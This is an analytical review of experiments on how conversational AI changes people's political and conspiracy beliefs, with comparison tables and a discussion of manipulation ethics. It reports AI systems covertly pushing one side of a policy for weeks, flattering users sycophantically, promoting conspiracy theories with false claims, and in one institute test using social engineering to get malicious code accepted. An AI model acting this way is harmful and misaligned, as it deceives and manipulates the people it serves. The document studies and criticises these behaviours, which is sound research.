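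Whether small effects accumulate also depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose a chatbot moves someone by 1 point every month, and 40% of any change remains a month later. The total rises to 1.4 points in the second month and 1.56 in the third, but never exceeds about 1.7, because old effects fade almost as fast as new ones are added. If 90% remained, the total would eventually approach 10 points. Repeated persuasion is therefore a much greater concern when changes in belief last, as they seem to for some conspiracy theories.

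Another reply is that chatbots have very large audiences. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If a covert chatbot did move opinion by 1 percentage point, using it on 100 million people could change a million answers. But Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever view each person held, while a company with a political goal would mostly want to convert opponents. If the public were evenly split, moving opponents by 1 point would change overall support by only half a point. This could matter in a very close referendum if the effect is real and most voters use the same chatbot.

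Campaigns can also start the conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of American campaigns used chatbots to text voters before the midterms. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, ran one of these campaigns, though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI". The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

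Unlike Kalla's covert chatbot, a campaign that texts voters can choose the subject, but it still needs people to reply. If it texted a million voters and 1.7% replied, it would have 17,000 conversations. Assuming the lasting 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues used, about 850 people would change their minds, which is less than 0.1% of those texted but could decide a close local race.

Unwanted messages could also harm the campaign that sends them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine a campaigner or an AI chatbot contacting them about a political issue. It found penalties both for trying to persuade people and for using AI.

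Average effects matter less to someone who needs to persuade only a few people. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), an overview from the UK AI Security Institute, mentions extremist groups that use AI to expand recruitment. Their recruiters can ignore everyone who doesn't reply. The overview also describes a model that, in the institute's own testing, used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. An attacker may need only one maintainer to agree. The institute cautions that such cases don't show how effective AI influence is.

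## Policy discussions in which the AI was not told to persuade

Kalla compared a covertly persuasive chatbot with an ordinary one, so the experiment could not show whether the ordinary chatbot also changed people's views. An assistant that is not told to persuade can still influence people through which facts it mentions and how it describes them. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx measured this influence in *DeliberationBench* and tried to judge whether it was good for the participants.

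Judging a chatbot's influence on policy views is difficult because people disagree about the right answer on most policies. If a chatbot raised support for a wealth tax, opponents might call it biased and supporters might call it informative. The researchers wanted a standard both sides could accept, so they took one from deliberative polling.

### How deliberative polling works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling at Stanford in the 1980s. It aims to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens and give them vetted, balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then retake the survey. Their average opinion often changes substantially, and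 they tend to know more about the subject afterwards.

The 65 proposals in the AI experiment came from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Three were from the America in One Room series, which covered taxes, benefits, energy and voting. Its proposals included a wealth tax, a monthly grant of $1,000 for every adult and a national holiday on election day. The fourth poll, the Meta Community Forum, supplied more than half of the proposals. It asked 393 people how chatbots should behave, including whether chatbots should be free to give answers that some people find offensive. The researchers left out some issues, including immigration, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

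In the AI experiment, 4,088 American adults rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned about three quarters of them to discuss that topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and the rest to chat about travel. In the policy discussions, the models' only standing instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. The participants' instructions encouraged them to use the chatbot as a discussion partner, and a prewritten opening message asked it to help them explore their own views. This may have made the conversations more reflective than ordinary requests for information. They lasted ten minutes on average, and 72% of participants enjoyed them.

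The researchers then calculated the average change in support for each proposal and correlated these changes with those in the original poll. In an invented example, deliberation moves support for three proposals by +0.9, +0.3 and −0.6 points, and AI conversations move it by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2. These changes are perfectly correlated, even though the AI's effects are only a third as large. The correlation therefore measures whether the same proposals gained and lost support, not whether the two processes had equally large effects.

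### How far the shifts matched

Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more in the AI conversations. The link was statistically significant for the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). It was not significant among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26), which suggests that it depended on discussing the policies.

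The contrast with the control group is less decisive than it looks, because that group was only a third as large, with about 85 people per topic. Its averages were therefore noisier, and a real link would have been harder to detect. A direct test of whether the link was stronger after policy discussions would be more convincing than finding a significant link in one group but not the other. On the other hand, random error in both the polls and the experiment weakens any correlation between them, so the true similarity may be greater than measured.

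The six models had similar effects. They differed significantly on only one topic, emissions targets, and that difference disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of tests. But fewer than 50 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed fairly large differences. Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures of quality, yet it seems to have influenced them about as much.

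It is harder to say how much people changed their minds. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on the America in One Room proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. The first figure, which counts movement in either direction, equals 9.4 points on a 0–100 scale. Hackenburg and colleagues coincidentally found the same average effect when they told models to persuade British adults, but their figure is the net movement towards the model's side. The researchers themselves describe the American shifts as modest by comparison.

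About 44% of participants said that the conversation had changed their views on at least one proposal. People can be poor judges of whether their views have changed, and their answers may depend on what they count as a change. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem. In that study, 770 Italian adults discussed climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, they rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. In one sample record, a participant rated their conviction at 100 and their change of opinion at 50.

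That person may have kept the same position for different reasons, or may not have read the questions carefully. Carrillo and colleagues did not ask for opinions before each conversation and describe no control conversation, so their data can't show which explanation is right. They also kept only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered, mostly because the others did not complete all four weeks. A hidden instruction told the models to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments, so they were not neutral discussion partners. Participants were randomly assigned to models, so researchers could still use the data to compare the models, but not to measure how much four weeks of conversation changed anyone's opinion.

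### Why partisan differences did not shrink

In the original polls, deliberation narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on the 0–10 scale. After the AI conversations, the gap barely changed, rising by 0.03 points.

Both results can occur with similar shifts in average opinion. In a hypothetical group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, Democrats rate a proposal at 7 and Republicans rate it at 3. If deliberation moves Democrats to 6.9 and Republicans to 4.1, average support rises by half a point and the gap between the parties narrows from 4 points to 2.8. If an AI conversation moves both groups up by half a point, average support rises by the same amount but the gap stays at 4.

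Opinions as a whole also spread out slightly after the AI conversations, with the standard deviation rising by about 0.1 points, whereas in the polls it had fallen by 0.13. The rise was not significantly different from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may have kept the two parties from converging, but they did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that people in the experiment talked only with an AI, while people in a deliberative poll meet members of the other party and hear why they disagree.

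A voice experiment gives some evidence about sycophancy. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 British adults to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). One group then spoke for up to 12 minutes with GPT-4o, which had no assigned position. In two other groups, the researchers told the model to maintain one side's position if it was tenable, but did not tell it to persuade. A control group recorded their views aloud without talking to an AI.

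Another model labeled 98% of the conversations with no assigned position as sycophantic, meaning that the AI reinforced the person's opinion without genuinely challenging it. People in sycophantic conversations felt that the AI agreed with them more, enjoyed talking to it more and found it more persuasive, but the amount their opinions changed did not differ significantly.

This doesn't rule out an effect of sycophancy on opinions. Only about 40 of the 452 AI conversations were free of it. The estimated difference between those conversations and the rest was close to zero, but the margin of error was about half a point, which is more than the average effect of talking to the model with no assigned position. The direction of movement counts somewhat against sycophancy as the explanation, at least for this topic. Average opinion moved towards "not far enough", and people who had started out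 thinking feminism had gone too far moved the most. If the model had simply encouraged everyone's existing views, people on both sides should have become more extreme.

### Influence without instructions

Frantzi and colleagues found that GPT-4o moved opinion on feminism by 0.37 points relative to the control group when it had no assigned position (95% interval about 0.1 to 0.6). When they told it to argue that feminism had not gone far enough, opinion shifted by 0.96 points. When they assigned it the opposite position, opinion moved 0.38 points the other way, about as much as with no assigned position. The model seemed to argue this position badly, addressing the stated reasons of only about a quarter of the people who disagreed with it.

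The lean towards feminism may come from the model's training. But the researchers note that coherent, widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far may be harder to find, and that some participants may have given the answer that seemed more socially acceptable. The experiment covered only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

Models use persuasive techniques even when nobody asks them to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated conversations that began with everyday questions from Reddit and used an AI system to label the techniques in the models' replies. That system found at least one technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies it labelled, compared with 63% of popular human comments on the same questions. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, so a clear explanation with reasons would usually count as a persuasive technique.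 Because the users were simulated, the study could not test whether people believed the replies.

### Can matching a poll show that influence was fair?

If models influence people without being told to, banning persuasive instructions can't remove that influence, so a standard for judging it would be useful. The argument for using deliberative polls as the standard is that people who disagree about taxes might still agree that balanced information, questions to rival experts and discussion with other citizens are a fair way to form an opinion. Participants also learn things, and they change their minds mainly because they recognise reasons they endorse. On this view, if a chatbot shifts opinions as deliberation does, there is an initial case that its influence is informed and respects people's autonomy.

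The benchmark measures only where opinions end up. Suppose deliberation raised support for geothermal energy because people learned how it works. A chatbot could raise support by the same amount with an invented story about a town whose heating bills fell to zero, and match the poll perfectly. Another chatbot might lower support by telling people about a real problem that engineers discovered after the poll, and it would look worse on the benchmark. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that different mechanisms can produce similar shifts, and that a model's influence could sometimes be better than a poll's.

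The polls are also open to dispute. No selection of briefing materials is completely free of bias. The method comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Poll results also go out of date, and those about AI do so quickly. Meta has a possible conflict of interest, because its forum supplied more than half of the proposals and it makes Llama, one of the six models in the experiment.

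These weaknesses would be much more serious if companies trained their models to match the polls, which the researchers advise against. The scores could then no longer be trusted, because a model could improve its score by learning which conclusions the citizens had reached and steering people towards them, without giving them the information or the chance to reflect that had made those conclusions worth respecting.

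Researchers can't tell from transcripts alone what changed a participant's mind, because the participant also shapes the conversation. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation* (2026) gives the example of a study of uncivil political discussion that assigns a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll to the same condition. Their conversations may differ for the same reasons that their opinions do. To find out whether the evidence in a policy discussion caused a change of mind, researchers would have to randomly vary what the model can say, as Costello and colleagues did when they stopped a model from using counterevidence.

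The benchmark is more useful for flagging possible problems than for ruling them out. If a model moved people strongly against the direction of a poll, that would be a good reason to read its conversations, especially if the shift benefited the company that made the model.

### Whether people learn anything

Learning is part of the appeal of deliberative polls, but *DeliberationBench* measured only opinions. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They had found that as many as 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for political information around the 2024 general election, so they wanted to know whether this left people misinformed.

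In the main experiment, 1,147 British adults rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of these subjects, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. People came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, mainly on the subjects they had researched, and the improvement was nearly identical with both tools. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes and search engine users in about 20.

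Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the chatbot and the search engine worked equally well, but their data do not rule out a difference larger than 0.05 on their statistical scale, the threshold below which they had decided beforehand to treat any difference as negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The whole interval would have to lie between −0.05 and 0.05 to establish that the difference is negligible. The average improvement was 0.26, so the chatbot's could have been smaller than the search engine's by about a third of that amount, or larger by half of it.

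In the American study *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to learn about crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or without outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and, on most measures, about as much as Google users.

Doing research also made the British participants' political views more progressive, again by about the same amount with either tool. This is relevant to the voice experiment because it suggests that people can become more progressive after using a chatbot for reasons other than the chatbot's own leanings. The information available on a subject may have the same effect however people find it.

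A further experiment with 1,711 people found no difference in how much they learned from ordinary GPT-4o and from versions told to be persuasive or sycophantic. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so its effects on belief could have cancelled out. The result therefore doesn't contradict the large effects other researchers found when they measured movement towards the model's side. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the result for persuasive chatbots as reassuring, but that result doesn't show that a chatbot pushing everyone towards the same falsehood would be harmless.

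Learning a few facts doesn't necessarily make people better at judging information. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* describes an experiment in which people discussed news items with a chatbot in three sessions over four weeks. They believed less misinformation afterwards but gained no lasting skill at telling true news from false. The chatbot was trying to persuade them with evidence. A chatbot that asked them to check claims themselves might have taught them more.

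### When people ask for advice

A chatbot's advice can change what people do without improving their understanding or their choice. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal studied this with real purchases in a laboratory. ProMarket reports experimental evidence that people who relied on conversational AI for shopping advice tended to spend more without getting better products.

*Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a field experiment with 645 households in Dallas County, Texas. All the households were given a website with personalised information and instructions for appealing against their property tax assessment. Half, chosen at random, could also ask a chatbot questions, and 78% of those did. Access to the chatbot raised the proportion who filed an appeal without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. The margin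 of error on that 9-point increase is roughly 8 points, so the true effect could be much smaller.

Holz and colleagues also examined what people clicked on and asked, and concluded that the chatbot had helped households evaluate the information and act on it. Everyone already had the basic information, so the extra appeals are unlikely to come from facts that only the chatbot could supply. Clicks and transcripts are more direct evidence of how people reached a decision than a match between average opinions, although they can't fully reveal someone's reasoning. The increase in appeals was smaller among less-advantaged households, so the chatbot may have been least helpful to people with the fewest other sources of advice.

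## How the results compare in size, durability and accuracy

The immediate effects range from almost nothing to about 17 points. The table gives effects in points on a 0–100 scale unless otherwise noted. A dagger (†) marks a figure that can't be compared directly with the others in its column, and a dash means there is no figure to compare. "Open" means the AI argued openly for a position, whether or not this was announced beforehand.

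| Experiment | Topic and starting view | AI's aim | Compared with | Immediate effect | Latest follow-up | Retained share | Accuracy of the AI's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Conspiracy theories, believers | Open, but AI called neutral | Unrelated chat | −16.8 and −12.3 | 2 months | About 100% | 99% of 128 claims true |
| Rabb and colleagues | Antisemitic conspiracy theories, believers | Open | Unrelated chat | −13.1 | 5 weeks | 49% | — |
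| Costello and colleagues (2026), standard GPT-4o | Conspiracy theories, people unsure | Open | Same people's earlier ratings† | +11.9 for, −12.9 against† | — | — | 23% false when arguing for, 5% against† |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 707 political issues, mixed views | Open | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 | 1 month | 36% and 42% | 81% accurate |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Ten British policies, mixed views | Open | Unrelated chat | 12.9 | 10 months (median) | 14% | Varied widely by model |
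| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Tuition fees for illegal immigrants, mixed views | Open | Unrelated video | 13 percentage points more supporters† | 5 weeks | 38% | — |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Harris or Trump, mixed views | Open, but AI called neutral | Rival's chatbot† | 2.9† | 1 to 2 months | 26% or 34%, by method | Pro-Trump messages 22.5 points lower† |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | Two main candidates, mixed views | Open | Rival's chatbot† | 10.0 and 9.9† | — | — | Right-wing side about 2 and 6 points lower† |
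| Kalla, one open conversation | An economic policy, mixed views | Open | Ordinary chatbot | 0.36 SD† | — | — | — |
| Kalla, eight covert weeks | An economic policy, AI took the opposite view | Hidden | Ordinary chatbot | 0.034 SD† | — | — | — |
| *DeliberationBench* | 65 policy proposals, mixed views | None | Chat about travel | 9.4 and 13.0, in either direction† | — | — | — |

Some of these figures are easier to compare once converted. In the election study, half the gap between opposing chatbots gives the average effect of one chatbot, roughly 1.5 points in the United States and 5 in Canada and Poland. If answers to Kalla's policy question had a standard deviation of 25 points, the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect would be 9 points, close to the British average of 9.4. The *DeliberationBench* figures can't be converted because they count movement in either direction.

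Summaries of these studies often quote the result for a subgroup. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* gives 3.9 points for the American election experiment, which is how far likely Trump voters moved towards Harris. This shift is more than twice the effect that one chatbot had on the average participant.

### Why some effects are larger

Evidence may move factual beliefs more than policy opinions, which also depend on values. But the ranges overlap, with effects of 12 to 17 points for debunking conspiracy theories and 9 to 13 points for arguing about British policies. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to discuss either a fact or a policy with the same model, so any difference could also come from the models, the participants or their starting views.

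Effects vary a lot even among conspiracy theories. When Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments, people who heard the case for the 9/11 attacks being an "inside job" and people who heard the case against differed by 38.7 points in their final belief. For theories about a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base, the gap was 18.3 points.

People's starting positions also limit how far they can move. In the British experiments on 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the AI, compared with 9.4 among all participants. For their first ten issues, they chose policies with moderate public support so that most people could move either way.

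This limit is clearest in the election study, in which Lin and colleagues asked people how likely they were to vote. Among Harris supporters who began below 100%, those who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot ended 5.2 points higher than those who talked with the pro-Trump one. Among those who began at 100%, the gap was only 0.5 points. In Canada, Carney supporters who began at 100% fell by 1.2 points after talking with the pro-Carney chatbot. The chatbot probably didn't put them off voting, since their answers could not go any higher and even a careless movement of the slider would lower the average.

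Committed believers had further to fall, which may also explain why debunking lowered their belief by more points than it lowered uncertain people's. In the first 2024 study, treated believers lost 21% of their initial belief. In the first experiment with uncertain people, belief fell by 12.1 points from an average of 55, or 22%. The two effects are almost the same as a share of starting belief, although the studies used different models.

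Measuring effects as a share of the possible change, however, alters the comparison between promoting the theories and debunking them. The model that argued for the theories raised belief by 13.6 points when it could have risen by about 45, which is 30% of the possible increase. The debunking model achieved 22% of the possible decrease. The two models were about equally persuasive in points, the scale the researchers chose, but promotion looks stronger as a share of the possible change. Neither measure is obviously the right one.

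The American election effect was probably so much smaller than the 22.7-point gap on psychedelic drugs among people without strong views partly because voters were already familiar with the candidates. But when Hackenburg and colleagues measured knowledge directly, it made only a modest difference to the AI's lead over human persuaders, which was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures don't measure the AI's total effect, so familiarity could still matter more than they suggest.

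The back-and-forth of a conversation does not always add much. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, Costello and colleagues replaced the dialogue with a single message answering the person's own reasons for believing the theory, and belief still fell substantially. The 200-word messages in the British experiments were clearly less persuasive than conversations, but they did not respond to anything the reader had written. A conversation may help mainly by letting the AI find out what it needs to answer.

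The largest difference in the table is between open and incidental persuasion. Kalla measured both on the same policy with randomly assigned groups, so they can be compared directly:

0.034 / 0.36 = 0.094

Eight weeks with the covert chatbot therefore had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. On the yes-or-no question, it had about a twentieth of the effect, but this ratio is less precise because an effect reported as 1 point could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 before rounding. Much of the gap is probably because the policy rarely came up.

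### Pooling the comparisons with human persuaders

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined the results of seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. The studies included 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so the researchers found no evidence that either was more persuasive overall.

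This average combines 12 comparisons, seven of which used a single written message instead of a conversation. Five of those seven used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Two comparisons measured how persuasive readers found the messages rather than whether anyone changed their mind. The results varied much more than chance would explain, so an average near zero doesn't mean that AI and humans performed equally well in each study.

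Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation with a statistical model that included the type of AI, the topic and whether people could reply. They estimated that AI did 0.49 SD worse with single messages than in conversations. However, they estimated five such differences from only 12 results, and they warn that the model may have fitted random noise. They also estimated that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models when the other factors were held constant, which is another reason for caution.

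The meta-analysis includes no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its search for studies ended on 22 May 2025. It also predates the contests with debaters and canvassers, in which the AI led ordinary survey workers by 8.2 points and elite debaters by 4.6. If the standard deviation is 25 points, those leads would be about 0.33 and 0.18 SD, both well above the top of the meta-analysis's interval. The later experiments are better evidence about conversations with current models, but the meta-analysis is still a useful summary of what older models could do, mostly with short messages.

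### Why some effects last longer

In the table, the share of the initial effect that remained ranges from about 100% for conspiracy beliefs after two months, through about two fifths for British political attitudes after one month, to 14% after ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the ten-month effect at 1.9 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3, so that share could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%.

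How much of an effect lasts can also depend on how researchers measure it. On a rating scale of immigration attitudes, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 scale points to 0.206 over five weeks, so 57% remained. When they counted supporters of the tuition policy, only about 38% of the effect remained. People whom the chatbot had barely moved into support would stop counting as supporters if they slipped back slightly. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since the standard errors imply a range of about 40% to 75% for the 57% figure.

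One explanation for the contrast between conspiracy theories and politics is that people hold the beliefs for different kinds of reasons. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory because of one piece of evidence loses that reason on learning that the evidence is wrong. Someone who hears good arguments for a higher pension age may still remember the arguments against it. But changes in conspiracy beliefs do not always last. Only 49% of the change remained after five weeks in the antisemitism experiment, and the follow-up results for theories about the attempt on Trump's life were weak or null, so the claim that debunking lasts depends heavily on one study.

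Later counterarguments could explain both patterns. Someone who stops believing a theory about the Kennedy assassination may hear nothing more about it for months. The American voters answered their follow-up survey in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when both sides were trying to persuade them, and people who discussed the assassination attempt did so while it was still in the news. This explanation is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to record what participants heard between the surveys or send counterarguments to randomly chosen participants.

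How carefully people think about an argument might also affect how long its effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues reasoned that the AI's effects might fade faster than those of human persuaders, because long, rapid AI messages leave less time to find objections. They found no sign of faster fading, but the humans' remaining effect was too close to zero to show that the AI's lasted better.

The results cannot be joined into one curve of steady decline, from 100% to about 40% after a month and 14% after ten. If an effect kept 39% of its size each month, less than 0.01% would be left after ten months. To end at 14%, it would have to keep about 82% each month.

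The one-month and ten-month results would both fit persuasion that fades quickly at first and slowly later. But they come from different people, issues and models, and any of these differences could produce the same pattern. To measure how persuasion fades, researchers would need to give everyone the same kind of conversation and randomly assign them to follow-ups after, say, a week, a month, three months or a year.

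### Politeness and missing participants

Some of the immediate change could be a demand effect, meaning that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. That could also explain some of the apparent fading. If participants had mostly been trying to help, telling them the AI's aim should have made them change their views more, but it did not in *Just the Facts* or *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. The latter used 60 British policy positions, chosen mainly because AI had been persuasive on them before, and in one version participants saw a card with the chatbot's exact instructions before they started.

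These results count against simple obedience, but a participant who learns the chatbot's goal does not necessarily know which result the researchers hope to find. Someone might read the card and conclude that the study is about resisting persuasion. A better test would tell a randomly chosen group which result the researchers expected, as Mummolo and Peterson did in ordinary survey experiments.

Costello and colleagues give another argument against demand effects. Models told to promote conspiracy theories raised participants' belief in them but barely changed which posts participants said they would share. The researchers argue that the hoped-for answer was equally obvious for both questions, so demand effects should have changed both answers. This is suggestive, but when participants answered the question about sharing, concern for their reputation could have outweighed any wish to please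 the researchers.

People might also have conceded only a detail. In the 2024 studies, participants rated a summary that often included the evidence they had given, so someone could accept that this evidence was wrong, lower their rating and still believe in the plot. To check, Costello and colleagues gave one group a summary without the evidence. They asked another group for a rating before people had explained their evidence, in case writing it down had inflated their first answer. The effect still appeared in both groups, so people seem to have revised the belief itself.

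Missing participants are a bigger problem for the follow-ups than for the immediate results. About 31% of people did not return for the ten-month survey. Hackenburg and colleagues found similar return rates among people who had talked with the AI and those who had talked with humans, and the AI's advantage held when they gave more weight to the kinds of people who had dropped out more often. It also held when they calculated bounds on how far the result could change if the two groups had lost different kinds of people.

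Those checks support the comparison between AI and humans more than the exact size of the remaining effect. If the AI had no lasting influence on participants who didn't return, its average effect across all participants would be about 1.3 points instead of 1.9. Either effect is small, so the missing participants don't change the main conclusion that most of the initial effect had faded.

### Three meanings of accuracy

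The accuracy figures in the table cover only the AI's individual claims, not whether the claims together gave a fair picture or whether the person ended up with a more accurate belief. A conversation can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Even the studies that rated individual claims used different cutoffs. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100, while Costello and colleagues counted one as false if it scored below 40. A claim that scored 45 would be inaccurate in the first study but not false in the second. Lin and colleagues rated whole messages, and the 2024 debunking study relied on a professional fact-checker and a small sample.

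The accuracy of the overall picture is harder to measure than the accuracy of each claim, because it also depends on what the AI leaves out. David Rand, who worked on several of these studies, told AIhub (*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission." Costello and colleagues describe this as a gap between the truth of each claim (local truth) and the truth of the conclusion the claims support (global truth). They did not score the overall picture directly, but a model that argues for a false theory gives a misleading picture even when its facts are right. The election study's scores reflect both the accuracy of the claims and the fairness of the picture, because its fact-checker sometimes penalised one-sided messages.

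Only some of the studies can show whether people's beliefs became more accurate. The conspiracy experiments come close, because nearly all the theories were false and a lower rating was usually more accurate. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy directly with a quiz, and Luettgau and colleagues tested whether people could tell true political statements from false ones. The British persuasion experiments, the election study and *DeliberationBench* mostly measured opinions, which have no correct rating.

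In the conspiracy experiments, more accurate claims from the model did not always lead to more accurate beliefs. When the version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued against the theories, 11.8% of its claims were false, but belief in the theories fell by 12.1 points on average. When the researchers told the standard model to be accurate and argue for the theories, only 5.9% of its claims were false, but belief rose by 4.6 points. In the quarter of those conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points.

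Participants' sense of how much they had learned was a poor guide to accuracy. In the contests with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that it was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. Changes in opinion were also linked about equally to both. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the differences in persuasion between conditions, while the total number of claims explained 89%. If people had been discounting the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better than the total.

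## What size, durability and accuracy show about autonomy

Researchers have measured how much conversations with AI change people's beliefs, how long the changes last and how accurate the AI's claims are. None of these directly measures autonomy. Whether they are useful evidence about autonomy depends on what makes influence wrong, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Accounts of manipulation

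*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), sorts most theories of manipulation into three groups. Some philosophers think manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. Others see it as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to believe something false, feel an unwarranted emotion or mistake a bad reason for a good one. A third group describes it as pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail, which makes refusing harder but not impossible.

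Each of these theories struggles with some ordinary cases. Nagging hides nothing and creates no false belief, yet most people would call it manipulative. A graphic warning about smoking may work on people's feelings without telling them anything new, but it doesn't seem manipulative. Noggle proposes that manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes, including the mistake of giving in against their better judgment. Some philosophers doubt that any definition can cover every case.

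The chatbots in these experiments mostly offered arguments, so trickery is usually the account of manipulation that fits them best. Someone who reads an invented statistic and draws a sensible conclusion from it is still reasoning. Massimo Renzo, whose work Noggle discusses, argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons instead of disabling it. Moti Gorin similarly describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

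It is less clear whether a system with no intentions of its own can manipulate people. Michael Klenk argues that manipulation can be a kind of negligence, in which someone influences people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. By that standard, the reward model in the British experiments looks suspect even when every sentence it chose was true, because its choice of drafts did not depend on whether they gave the person a good reason.

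In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Influence is hidden if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it. One of their examples is a psychiatrist's advertisement that appears only to people who are probably depressed, at the times of day when they feel worst. They argue that the basic harm is to the way the person decides, so it occurs even when the manipulator means well and the person ends up better off. They add that manipulation may still be justified in an emergency.

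This definition doesn't settle every case either. Kalla's covert chatbot hid its aim for eight weeks, but whether it also exploited a weakness is debatable. Trusting an assistant to be neutral could be a weakness, or it could be a sensible habit that the chatbot abused.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google, apply similar ideas to chatbots in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They distinguish between outcome harms, which come from what a person ends up believing or doing, and process harms, which come from how the AI influenced them. They define rational persuasion as offering relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation as misrepresenting information or exploiting biases in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making.

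Rational persuasion causes no process harm on this account, but it can still have bad results. Someone might give you good reasons to cook a child a nutritious meal when neither of you knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations often mix rational persuasion with manipulation, which makes it hard to classify a whole conversation as one or the other.

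Sarah Buss disputes that manipulation undermines autonomy, arguing that manipulated people still make their own choices. One reply is that false information leaves people less able to achieve their chosen aims. Epistemic autonomy is also narrower than freedom of choice, and invented evidence interferes with it even when people remain free to act as they like.

AI companies have published standards for their models. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version of the company's rules, encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude and helps shape them in training. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy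 theories in 97% of the conversations in which researchers told it to, so testing is still needed to see how models behave in practice.

### What the size of a change can show

A large change in belief can come from good or bad influence. GPT-4o moved uncertain people about as far towards conspiracy theories as away from them. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives grounds to expect such results. She argues that manipulators use reasons as tools for influencing people, and that for this purpose "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one."

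A small effect doesn't show that the influence was acceptable either. Kalla's covert chatbot barely changed people's views, but anyone who asked it about the policy got a one-sided answer from what looked like an ordinary assistant. A company that did this to its customers would wrong them even if their views stayed the same, just as someone who reads your letters wrongs you even if they learn nothing.

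Comparing effects is more useful than looking at one effect alone. The chatbots in *Just the Facts* and the election study were much less persuasive when researchers stopped them from using evidence, which counts against the idea that people were just giving in to a fluent or friendly machine. But to find out whether people judged the evidence well, researchers have to compare good evidence with bad, which these experiments didn't do.

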